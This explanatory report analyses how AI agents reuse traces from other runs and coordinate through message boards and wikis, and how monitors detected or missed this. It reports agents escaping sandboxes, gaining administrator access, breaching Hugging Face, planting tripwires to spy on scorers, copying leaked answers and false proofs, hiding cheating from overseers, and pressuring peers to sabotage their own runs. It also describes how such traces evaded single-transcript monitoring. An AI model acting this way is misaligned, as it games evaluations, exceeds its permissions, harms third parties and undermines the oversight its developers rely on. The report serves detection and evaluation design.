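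Private questions can also leak during the test. An agent that enters part of a question into a search engine reveals that part, and the agents on DSEWiki posted both questions and answers. An evaluator can prevent direct copying by giving every run a different version of the question, such as one about another state or year. An earlier run's answer would then be wrong, although its method might still help. The versions must be equally difficult, which is hard to guarantee.

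Removing impossible tasks could reduce the number of agents that go looking for help. Nearly all the tasks agents discussed on the ExploitGym board were ones no model had solved. AISI also found that some of its agents had faulty instructions that made the task appear impossible without breaking the rules, and it now plans to check that every task can be solved by the intended route. This would not eliminate the problem, since some AISI agents broke the rules even though they had everything they needed.

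Impossible tasks are also difficult to identify. If OpenAI removed all 198 unsolved ExploitGym tasks, it would probably lose some that a better model could solve, and it needs those to measure further progress. A safer rule is to keep a hard task only if a person or program has demonstrated a valid solution, but producing those solutions takes expert time. OpenAI says that faults in its systems and the scale of its training make it hard to ensure that every training task is solvable as intended.

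### Re-running flagged answers and reporting run order

When a check finds a copied answer, the evaluator can mark it wrong, discard it or run the question again without the leak. Marking it wrong is a reasonable penalty if the instructions forbade copying, but it underestimates ability, because the agent might have answered correctly without copying. Discarding it can bias the score if agents tend to copy on harder questions. A new run gives the fairest estimate, as long as the agent cannot find the original leak or anything the first run left behind.

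When Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp scores by blocking the leaks, Claude Opus 4.6 still answered 8 of 11 flagged questions correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, answered 5 of 11, and its score in the multi-agent setup fell from 82.62 to 82.07 percent. The smaller model may have depended more on leaks, but with so few questions the difference could be due to chance.

For the single-agent version of Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic marked nine flagged answers wrong without running them again, which lowered the score from 74.72 to 74.01 percent. If about half of those answers would have been correct in a new run, the fair correction was closer to 0.4 points than 0.7.

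An inflated score can sometimes be corrected without a new run. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a scoring program that changed the data it was checking and did not restore it, which raised the success rate from 65.5 to 94.3 percent. The researchers corrected this by replaying the agents' recorded actions, which lowered scores by 24 to 34 points, depending on the agent, and changed the ranking of the top agents. Replaying costs less than running the agents again, but it works only if the fault was in the scoring, because a copied answer would pass again when replayed.

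Both methods depend on detecting the problem. Run order can reveal a problem that nobody suspected. When Casheekar and Tangirala ran B before A, the interference disappeared, which showed that it came from A. Evaluators can easily record when each run started and ended, then check whether the pass rate on the same tasks rises over time.

Evaluators can also alternate between models instead of testing one after the other. In the earlier example, two equally good models scored about 27 and 41 percent because the second had more traces to find. If the evaluator had alternated them, both would have averaged about 34 percent. The comparison would have been fair, but both scores would still have been well above the true 20 percent.

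OpenAI could compare earlier and later runs on ExploitGym because it added more groups of runs on July 10 and 11, after the message board had started. A higher pass rate in the later groups would suggest that the board had helped, as long as the groups had the same tasks, models and limits on reasoning.

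## Whether found traces amount to coordination

A rising pass rate may show that agents benefited from earlier runs, but it does not show that they worked together, because an agent can benefit from a file whose writer never expected a reader. The concepts of stigmergy, from biology, and focal points, from game theory, help distinguish coordination from benefit alone.

### Termites, and strangers in a city

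The French entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the term stigmergy in 1959 to explain how insects in a colony can each work as if alone while their combined activity looks coordinated (Theraulaz and Bonabeau, *A Brief History of Stigmergy*). He found that insects take their cues from what they have already built. A termite that adds material to the nest changes the structure that prompted it to build, and the changed structure then prompts another action (*Embracing the Creativity of Stigmergy in Social Insects*, 2014). Heylighen (2016), in *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I*, defines stigmergy generally as a process in which one agent's work leaves a trace that stimulates further work, by the same agent or others, without planning, control or direct contact.

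*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight AI agents had the same wholesale costs and each tried to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board, so the prices they posted as part of their ordinary work were enough to coordinate them.

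The economist Thomas Schelling described focal points in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to* retells the example of two strangers who have to meet in a city but cannot talk beforehand. Each goes to the place that seems obvious, expecting the other to find it obvious too. If the city has one famous railway station, they may well meet there, although neither has left the other a sign.

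Schelling's strangers want to meet, and each thinks about what the other will do. Agents can make the same choice without wanting to match or thinking about each other. When Anthropic set a group of agents to build a computer game, 18 of 30 named their code branch "mvp-game-loop", though they had no reason to want matching names. noze calls DSEWiki a focal point because the agents there had learned the same probabilities in training, but shared habits could have led them there without any of them thinking about the others. The agent that started the main ExploitGym message board was more like Schelling's strangers, because it considered where other agents might look.

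### From a stray trace to divided labor

The documented cases differ in how much the agents' actions depended on each other. In the simplest cases, an agent reads something that another run left without a reader in mind. Agents may also converge on the same place, either because they reason similarly or because earlier traces lead them there. Their actions depend on each other more when one agent requests something and another supplies it, and most when agents divide a job and each needs the others' parts.

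| Case | Furthest point with good evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ResearchGym folders | Reading a trace | Claude Code copied files from runs that had finished and had addressed nobody |
| Grok's surname | Reading a trace | Grok apparently found a meme about its own earlier posts |
| BrowseComp query pages | Reading a trace | An agent recognized earlier searches, but nobody has shown that the pages changed where agents searched |
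| DSEWiki | Answering requests | Agents asked for answers and pooled their results |
| OpenAI's package store, May to early July | Answering requests | OpenAI confirmed two-way messages, but there is little evidence of assigned work |
| ExploitGym message board | Dividing labor | Agents gave each other hundreds of assignments and carried many of them out |

Agents converged on DSEWiki about three weeks before they began messaging each other explicitly, according to the timeline in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. On most of the other sites that Axios described, agents never moved on to explicit messaging. Pooling answers on DSEWiki could also have been a loose division of labor, if agents chose to look up figures that nobody had posted yet. Only their chains of thought would show whether they did.

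Some agents in the package store may have divided work before the ExploitGym board existed. Wijk and colleagues read a transcript from June 26 in which an agent found a "bulletin board" where agents with different tasks were trying to help each other. The transcript also seemed to describe one of them as giving instructions and coordinating the others. This fits Nextgov's report that agents assigned each other work, but one transcript is not enough to establish how common such coordination was.

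Agents on the ExploitGym board had rules for sharing work, and used the words HOLD, VETO, owner and STOP to manage files and systems that several of them depended on. In one case, a team had placed a modified program in the store that only one agent, its owner, was supposed to change. The program disappeared and the owner did not respond. A teammate tested its own copy, looked up how another agent had handled a similar emergency, announced a countdown, and uploaded the copy when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

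The rules could also restrain agents. One agent asked the board for permission to email a researcher about access to a dataset. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped it. The rules sometimes failed, however. An agent with a higher-stakes proposal allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto, and another found that someone had apparently overwritten its work despite its HOLD.

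Wijk and colleagues warn that GPT-5.6 Sol, which they used to analyze most of the material, may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. This matters more for accounts of particular episodes, such as the missing program, than for the basic finding, because the messages themselves survive, and about 25,000 of the roughly 63,000 that were not files were addressed to particular agents.

### Whether query pages could become focal points

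The BrowseComp case could become more like coordination if the query pages led later agents to converge on the same approach. Agents with the same question search in similar ways, so their pages will cluster around a few phrasings. As the clusters grow, later agents might follow them instead of choosing their own approach.

There is good evidence that similar agents make similar choices. When Anthropic asked agents to write short fiction without guidance on the subject, several agents across several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". If agents choose the same title from so many possibilities, they probably also choose similar queries when a question gives them specific clues.

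However, a page without an answer may give a later agent little to use. The similarity that leads an agent to the page also makes the page less informative. If the agent was about to type the same query, it learns only that somebody else has typed it. It could learn more from an earlier agent's unusual idea, but it is less likely to search for the words that would find that page. Agents answering a question also have no reason to match each other's searches, whereas Schelling's strangers have a reason to go to the same place.

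This objection is convincing for a single page but less so for a large cluster. If 20 page titles mention one candidate and none mentions another, an agent might take the repetition for evidence. Agents could also start using the pages to communicate. An agent that realized others were reading them could search a shop's website for the question together with its answer, which would create a page containing both. OpenAI found agents passing messages in web addresses in a similar way during training, though nobody has reported this on BrowseComp.

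An experiment could settle whether the pages draw agents together. Researchers would need a fixed collection of documents, such as the one in BrowseComp-Plus, to which they could add query pages. They would give the same questions to four groups of agents:

- The first group would find no query pages.
- The second would find pages made from earlier agents' queries on the same question.
- The third would find the same number of pages made from queries on other questions.
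- The fourth would find pages that all named the same wrong candidate.

Agents in the first group would already search alike, because they run the same model. If agents in the second group searched even more alike, the pages would be acting as focal points. If they searched less alike, they would probably be using the pages to avoid repeating each other's work, which is closer to dividing labor. The third group would show whether any such page changes an agent's behavior, for example by making it suspect a test. The fourth would show whether repetition can mislead an agent.

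The researchers should also compare accuracy and the number of searches, since agents could converge without doing better. With one run on each of BrowseComp-Plus's 830 questions and an accuracy near 60 percent, the difference in accuracy between two groups would have a standard error of about 2.4 points. Detecting an effect of a point or two would take several runs per question.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

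Some agents on the ExploitGym board risked failing their own tasks to get information for others. Wijk and colleagues call these "self-risking experiments". These experiments are the best test of why agents helped each other, because the benefit went to other agents.

One kind of experiment used a tripwire, a script that an agent set up before submitting its answer. The script would detect when a program read the flag file and post details to the board. An agent called 49903 thought of this as a way to observe the scorer, which an agent normally never sees at work because it stops running when it submits. The script could not help the agent that set it up, and a fault in it could interrupt the scorer and make that agent fail.

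Several agents near the end of their budgets tried this on July 9. Some set off their own tripwires by mistake and apologized to the board, but a few got a message back from the real scorer. On July 11, after a dozen or more agents had offered suggestions or code, a tripwire that agent URI23816B had left revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

Some agents volunteered to crash their own target programs to try to make the system reload an easier version that agents had placed in the store. One agent received permission only if it accepted "permadeath", since it could not recover its original target. Another, 53927, agreed to try to make its container reset and never reported back. Its transcript ends right after the experiment, and other agents warned everyone not to repeat it.

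Agents that organized these experiments mostly recruited others with little budget left, and sometimes pressured them. One agent, KAM1196A, promised to crash its target and then tried to delay by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that the information would save hundreds of agents. It added that KAM1196A had nothing to lose, because KAM1196A had already seen the calculated flag and the scorer would disqualify it. KAM1196A wrote that its "gut says don't throw away" the remaining budget, but apparently went ahead.

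EARLY[big], an agent with a very large budget left, worried that ending its run would forfeit its chance of passing. When others pressed it, it decided that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" and agreed to end the run. 49903, which invented the tripwire, was more cautious. It deleted its own tripwire minutes before submitting because it thought the script might make it fail.

Most of the volunteers whose reasoning is known thought they were giving up very little. They were wrong, because OpenAI's scorer would have accepted the calculated flag. The message to KAM1196A asked it to submit a deliberately wrong flag instead, so if it complied, it failed a task it could have passed.

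### Why agents left material for others

Agents may leave notes only for their own use. *An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment* points out that an agent that has broken out of its sandbox would naturally leave its notes wherever it is. Another agent may then benefit from them by accident. This explanation doesn't assume that agents are interested in other agents, and it fits the early lists of links on DSEWiki and many of the notes that OpenAI found in its training runs. But it cannot explain the tripwires, which were meant to report after the agent had stopped and could no longer read anything.

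OpenAI attributes the behavior to habits that agents carried over from training with its collaboration tool. It has not said whether it rewards helper agents for the success of the whole job. If it does, they would have no reason to check whether an assignment benefits them. Such an agent might treat a message on the board as an instruction from a lead agent.

Some of the volunteers' reasoning supports this. KAM1196A first agreed because it thought it "should obey" the collective, and the agent that accepted permadeath noted that its team was asking for the test. But obedience does not explain why agents set up the first tripwires without orders, or why 49903 weighed the risks for itself and backed out. The training may have taught agents to be helpful to each other in general, as well as to follow instructions, but that explanation is harder to distinguish from concern for others.

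A third possibility is that agents helped others to get help in return. They were all looking for a way to trick the scorer, so one agent's discovery could benefit everybody. An agent with days left could expect others to answer its questions and test its ideas. For example, the newcomer that asked PHASEONE10841 for its notes offered something in return. Exchange could explain most of the ordinary messages even if the agents had no concern for one another.

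Exchange is a weaker explanation for help from an agent that is about to stop, because nobody can return the favor. According to the investigators' paraphrase, one agent setting up a tripwire noted that it would not see the result and called the act altruistic. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents often shared discoveries with no clear benefit to their own tasks, and did not seem to hold back while others did the work. An agent might keep a habit of returning favors even when no favor can come back, but it would then no longer be pursuing its own score.

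The last explanation is that agents cared about other instances' scores. An agent rewarded in training for its group's total score should give up its own point whenever others gain more than one. *An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment* warns that such an agent might have no clear limit on whose scores it counts, and might come to care about the scores of every instance of its model, or even of every AI. KAM1196A's reasoning sounds much like this, since it compared the high value of the information to many agents with the low value of its own run.

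A simple calculation shows how much concern the experiments required. Let L be the drop in an agent's own chance of passing, B the number of extra passes it expects others to gain, and λ the value it places on another agent's pass compared with its own. It should volunteer if

λB > L

Suppose an agent believes that it has a 5 percent chance of passing and that the experiment will bring others 100 passes. It should volunteer if it values another agent's pass at more than 1/2,000 of its own. So the choices of agents that considered their own scores lost reveal very little about how much they cared about the others.

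Agent 49903's case is more informative because it still expected to pass. It thought the riskier script might reduce its chances by more than 20 percentage points. If it had valued other agents' passes as much as its own, even one extra expected pass among them would have justified the risk. It backed out, so it either considered the information almost worthless to others or valued its own score much more highly than theirs.

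Agents can work against each other even when they are copies of the same model. Anthropic gave three instances of one model access to the same program and told each to convert it to a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The instances assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging each other's work. With Anthropic's later model Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, but with older models many ended by force or not at all. These agents had conflicting goals, unlike most of those on the ExploitGym board.

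The evidence best fits a combination of these explanations. Note-keeping probably produced many of the first traces, and exchange accounts for much of the later traffic. The experiments in which agents put themselves at risk also required some willingness to help others or follow their instructions, though not necessarily a strong one. According to the investigators' rough labels for 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face, 21 mentioned helping peers or the collective and 25 mentioned an assignment or division of labor. Far more were interested in the scorer, which also mattered to their own tasks.

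OpenAI could test whether agents help out of obedience or concern for others by giving them the same opportunity to help under different conditions. The test could vary whether agents are ordered to help or told only that the information would be useful, and whether they still have a good chance of passing or none. Agents that had learned mainly to obey would help more when ordered to, while agents that cared about others' scores would help more when others stood to gain more.

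### When developers provide the channel

Developers sometimes let agents share their work openly, which makes it easier to measure whether sharing helps. Anthropic gave 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview a shared forum and identical instructions to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. The forum agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents using Anthropic's usual method, in which each searches an assigned part of the code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

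The group found about 10 flaws per million tokens, compared with about 3 for the independent agents. But the group could search anywhere, and roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the core directories where the independent agents had to look. Anthropic judged the two methods comparable when counting only flaws in those directories. By that count, the group still found about 5 flaws per million tokens, even though it used some of its tokens to search elsewhere.

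The agents in the group built tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw, so they divided labor. The comparison does not show how much this helped, because the independent agents also had less freedom. A fairer test would give 45 agents the same instructions, freedom and number of tokens as the group, but no forum. The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, so using both would have found more than either alone.

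A forum helped less when agents had to build on each other's code. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, groups running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 edited the same files but did not combine most of their changes, often because the changes conflicted. Groups running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mostly by having agents stay out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 groups both edited the same files and combined most of their changes. Telling agents which teams to form or making one of them chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

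Google DeepMind's agents reused each other's work even though they were competing. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an experiment in which 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. The researchers told them to collaborate and not to cheat, and gave them a message board, private messages and a shared library. When the scorer accepted a proof, the system automatically added it to the library. Each problem closed once an agent solved it, so the agents were also competing to solve it first.

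The agents had genuinely solved 37 problems when one called prover-theta discovered it could change the meaning of the symbols in a theorem. This made an unproved conjecture trivially true without changing its text, and the scorer accepted the proof. Other agents found the false proofs in the library, worked out the trick and copied it. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems. Clark, in *Import AI 472*, quotes the researchers' finding that the trick spread first through the library and later through messages between agents.

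The spread of false proofs was close to stigmergy in Grassé's sense. A false proof was a by-product of one agent's attempt to score, and it prompted others to produce more, without any need for them to care about each other or agree on a plan. Fourteen of the 100 agents cheated, including five that had refused at first. One of them saw others cheat without consequences and decided that the warning against cheating was a bluff.

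The same proofs prompted 24 other agents to refuse to cheat and to oppose it, for example by warning others, reporting the flaw or stopping work in protest. One of them, prover-rho, tested the trick, found that it worked, and posted a public warning instead of using it. The other 62 agents never noticed the cheating and kept working on genuine proofs until there were no problems left.

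## How the reuse was detected and missed

People who monitor AI agents usually check one run at a time, but reuse involves at least two. In the invented lighthouse example, Monday's run saves notes to a file and Tuesday's run opens it. Agents routinely do both, so neither transcript looks suspicious on its own. A reviewer has to connect the two to see where Tuesday's answer came from.

OpenAI's agents could use the first message board in the package store with the login they already had for installing packages. OpenAI has since tested auto-review, a safeguard from its coding product that has a second model check any action needing special permission. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face transcripts that OpenAI tried it on, but it might not check an agent reading a note in a package store, since that may not need special permission.

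A single transcript can reveal reuse if the agent writes down what it has found. The ResearchGym researchers caught Claude Code because it wrote about files "from the previous run", and one of OpenAI's agents wrote "There is a shared message board". But someone has to read the transcripts, and before the breach, OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring had concentrated on agents doing coding work inside the company, not on research runs like these.

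The agents could also have alerted someone themselves. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered telling a person about others' hacking or cheating. They found between three and six, none of which told anyone. Some thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone. One agent that noticed an exposed private key posted an urgent warning on the message board instead.

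### What OpenAI noticed between May and July

| Date (2026) | What came to light | What people understood | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The team had seen both behaviors | Agents kept using the board |
| June 27 | A security tool detected a scan of OpenAI's research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and recognized the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
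| July 4–5 | The package store failed under heavy use | Responders found that agents had gained administrator access, but leaders did not recognize the board's significance | OpenAI rebuilt the store, and tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19–20 | A security tool detected unusual activity involving accounts and permissions | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and the next day to the Hugging Face breach | OpenAI stopped the runs |

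Only the May observation began with agents communicating. The later signals came from side effects of their activity, such as the network scan and the overloaded store. If the agents had only exchanged notes, these security tools might never have raised an alarm.

The responders on June 27 worked out that agents were using the store both as a message board and as a way to reach other systems. OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff let the run continue. They may have thought that scanning a network was normal in a hacking test.

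Their findings did not reach the leaders who handled the store's failure a week later, although some staff had by then known about the message board for almost six weeks. OpenAI therefore repaired the store as it might have after an ordinary break-in. The company now acknowledges that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

Stopping the run on June 27 might not have been enough, because agents started a new board within days even after OpenAI replaced the whole store.

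The new board was in use for almost 11 days before the July 19 alert. By then, Hugging Face had noticed the attack, locked the agents out and announced the breach. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection on July 20 by comparing their records. OpenAI had found Hugging Face login details among files that agents had saved on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins after its own investigation, which also found the address of OpenAI's package store. Neither company's records alone had been enough to identify the attackers.

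OpenAI did not begin stopping the runs until about five and a half hours after the July 19 alert. During that time, agents took control of a machine that the store ran on and created a new administrator account.

### How investigators matched messages with agents

Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the links between agents afterwards. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They began with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from the message board, and ended with about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries. Most of the entries were fragments of about 6,000 files, and about 63,000 were separate messages.

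To estimate how many transcripts they were missing, they picked messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. On their second visit, they had about 285 transcripts and could find the writers of only 3 of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 such messages and found the writers of a quarter of them. Most of the relevant transcripts were evidently missing, so OpenAI searched its records for every ExploitGym run that mentioned the board's location.

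This produced most of the final collection of transcripts. The investigators then sampled another 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that posted them, identified the likely agent behind six more, and found no writer for one. They concluded that their transcripts included the agents responsible for well over 95 percent of the board's activity. Because the sample was small, the true figure could be slightly lower, but the collection was clearly much more complete than before.

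The investigators also looked for agents that had read the messages. A language model went through the transcripts in sections and picked out the most important messages that each agent had written, or had read and acted on. The investigators matched the messages written with the messages read, and had the model score how much each one changed what its reader did. The database has about 110,000 messages, which is more than the board contained, partly because it includes some that agents tried and failed to post.

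The order of events was also uncertain, because the transcripts did not record when each action took place. The investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent had checked a clock. When they tested these estimates against known times, the typical error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. An error that large could make an agent appear to have copied a method from another agent that discovered it later.

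Three people could not read all this material in six days, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used about $400,000 worth of computing credits and wrote more than a thousand pages, but they made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. Because GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, the investigators could not rule out that it misrepresented some events, though they saw no sign that it had. They expect they missed other errors, and think a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of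 them.

The investigators also misread some things. Until their third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" referred to a phase of a group project, when it was part of an agent's name. They learned this only after they had enough transcripts to match the messages to their writers.

### What outsiders could see on the wikis

The researchers who found the posts on DSEWiki had much less evidence. They were looking for traces of AI agents on public websites and discovered the posts in late August, according to TechSpot, about two months after the main activity stopped. They could read what agents had written but not their chains of thought. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* notes that some deleted pages are unrecoverable because the wikis did not keep every short edit.

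The researchers could usually connect a writer with a reader only if the reader also posted something, such as a report that a method had worked. They did not have OpenAI's transcripts, so unlike Wijk and colleagues, they could not trace posts back to runs to check how complete their collection was.

The wiki's moderator thought the agents' links were spam. That was reasonable based on the posts alone, since a list of links doesn't show that another agent will use it to pass a test.

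People at OpenAI seem to have found the wiki on June 21, six days before the security alert about the package store. No published account shows whether the people who dealt with one discovery knew about the other. Anyone who knew about both would have had good reason to suspect a general pattern rather than a quirk of one hacking test.

### Whether agents admit to cheating

Asking agents whether they reused earlier runs' artifacts is unreliable. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope or against its rules that reaches the goal through a shortcut the task should not permit, whether or not the agent intends to deceive anyone. This would include reading another run's answer if the task did not allow it, but the study does not report such cases separately.

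The agents had to find a secret flag in a simulated computer system. A language model then checked each transcript for attempts to cheat. Every model tried to cheat in some of its runs, for example by searching the internet for solutions or probing the test software for the answer. AISI treats its counts as minimums because the monitoring model may have missed some attempts. More capable models were not consistently more or less likely to cheat.

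The models did not reliably mention the cheating when AISI asked about their behavior, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they admitted the action but said it was allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. An agent that opens an earlier run's notes might similarly see them as an ordinary part of its workspace.

The models' chains of thought were also incomplete and often contained no reasoning about the cheating. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write for each action, rarely wrote any for the cheating action. In other cases, a model considered whether something would be cheating and then did it anyway.

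AISI combines automated monitoring with manual review, and checks transcripts by hand for every capability test it publishes. In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible, and a security alert revealed that the agent had run code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems. As at OpenAI, a security tool caught an attempted break-in, but it would probably have missed an agent that only read a file.

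### Notes that researchers planted

Researchers who plant a note themselves already know who wrote it. Gerson and Aditya, working in the AI safety training program MATS, built a test in which a model takes a math exam and has to report anything suspicious. In a scratchpad file, the model finds a message in which a supposed earlier instance of itself says it made the questions easier so that evaluators could not measure its ability accurately.

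A model that leaves this out of its report is hiding the tampering, and the instructions are clear enough that confusion is an unlikely explanation. In a companion post, Aditya and Gerson attribute one case of deception by DeepSeek R1 to the model trying to stay consistent with its own supposed earlier behavior. They did not see this in the other models they studied. The case suggests that evaluators cannot count on an agent to report a suspicious note, especially one it believes it wrote.

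In another test by Gerson and Aditya, the model has to describe every file in a folder. In one file, a supposed earlier instance asks the model to leave that file out to avoid retraining. Gerson and Aditya consider this a poor test of a model's own motives, because the note supplies both the action and a reason for it. But it could still be a good test of whether a note changes what its reader does, which is what matters for detecting reuse.

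The researchers' main method for identifying causes, changing a file's contents and rerunning the test, would also work for reuse. In one test, a model had to improve a fundraising email and came across a legal document about the company's role in mass surveillance. Kimi K2.5 disclosed that role to investors in 65 percent of runs, but never did so when the researchers replaced the passage with routine text. An evaluator who suspects that a note helped an agent could repeat the run several times with and without the note.

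### Records of who wrote and who read each file

The most direct way to detect reuse is to record which run wrote each file and which runs later opened it. This was difficult in OpenAI's package store because many runs shared one login and looked like the same user. OpenAI stopped giving new runs the shared login in early July, but agents could still browse the rebuilt store without logging in.

Each run could have its own identity, which the store would attach to everything the run writes. An evaluator could then list every case in which one run opened something another had created. The evaluator would have to leave out packages that the store downloaded for one run and supplied to another. The remaining list should be almost empty, since agents installing software have no reason to read each other's files. Even a few entries would be worth investigating.

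The store's records would not have covered DSEWiki, but OpenAI controlled the agents' side of the connection, so its transcripts should contain what each agent sent to the wiki and what it received. An evaluator could search what later runs received for long, unusual phrases that earlier runs sent. A name such as GrocerySequenceAgentApr27 is unlikely to appear in two runs by chance. With a searchable index, the evaluator would not need to compare each of the about 200 million possible pairs among 20,000 runs.

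Evaluators already search large collections of transcripts for other problems. In an earlier study, UK AISI analyzed 6,390 transcripts from nine models, which had each attempted 71 hacking tasks ten times. AISI compared the transcripts' lengths and found that about 30 percent of one model's runs were unusually long. In those runs, nearly all of the model's messages were refusals. Someone reading a single transcript could have seen the refusals, but not that they affected almost a third of the model's results.

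The language model that AISI used to label messages could not have detected reuse, because it read them one at a time and did not see the results of tool calls. It would have needed to see both what one agent wrote and what another received.

### Combining weak signals

When many runs reuse artifacts, a monitor has many chances to notice. Suppose 50 of 20,000 runs use a message board, and the monitor has only a 10 percent chance of recognizing this in each of the 50. If its mistakes are independent, it has a 99.5 percent chance of catching at least one.

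Correct alerts are hard to tell from false ones. If the monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary runs, it will produce about 200 false alarms and only about five correct alerts. A reviewer who looks at each alert separately could easily dismiss all five. But if all five mention the same folder, a program that groups alerts by the files and websites involved would make the connection obvious.

Developers need examples with known answers to measure how often a monitor is right. METR (2025) released 10,919 labeled agent transcripts for this purpose. A similar dataset for reuse would also have to identify which runs had read each other's work, since labels on individual transcripts cannot record links between runs.

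### Marked test files

Evaluators can also add files that no agent needs for its task to a shared store, each with a unique code. If one of these codes appears in a transcript, the agent has read material it was not meant to use. A file could also contain a distinctive wrong answer. A run that submitted this answer would almost certainly have copied it. Copying is harder to establish when the answer is correct.

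Such files show only what happens in the places where the evaluator puts them. They can also change the behavior they are meant to detect. A marked file that looks like another agent's note could encourage an agent to start communicating, as stray notes did in OpenAI's training runs. A file that looks like ordinary leftover data would be less likely to do this.

### OpenAI's changes since July

On July 20, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and cut its research sandboxes off from the package store. It later removed the store from that system. In its August 26 report, it said it was adding decoys, similar to marked test files, to detect intruders.

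By the same date, OpenAI had begun monitoring chains of thought during reinforcement learning and in tests of its most advanced models. It aims to cover every run in which a model can use tools. The monitors also examine the agent's actions, which matters because agents do not always write about what they are doing.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something concerning. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams cannot show within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are now expected to pause the activity. On June 27, responders confirmed that agents were using a message board and let the run continue. Under the new rule, they should have paused it if the alert was serious enough to page them.

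OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible because many agents wrote openly about the board. But the board started about two and a half days before the break-in, so agents could have exchanged messages for more than a day before the alert. OpenAI also made this estimate after studying the incident in detail, and its monitors may do less well with unfamiliar behavior.

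As of August 26, OpenAI was still developing rules about which behaviors staff must report to other teams. The planned list includes unauthorized coordination between agents or runs, even without a security breach. That rule would have covered what the internal team saw in May.
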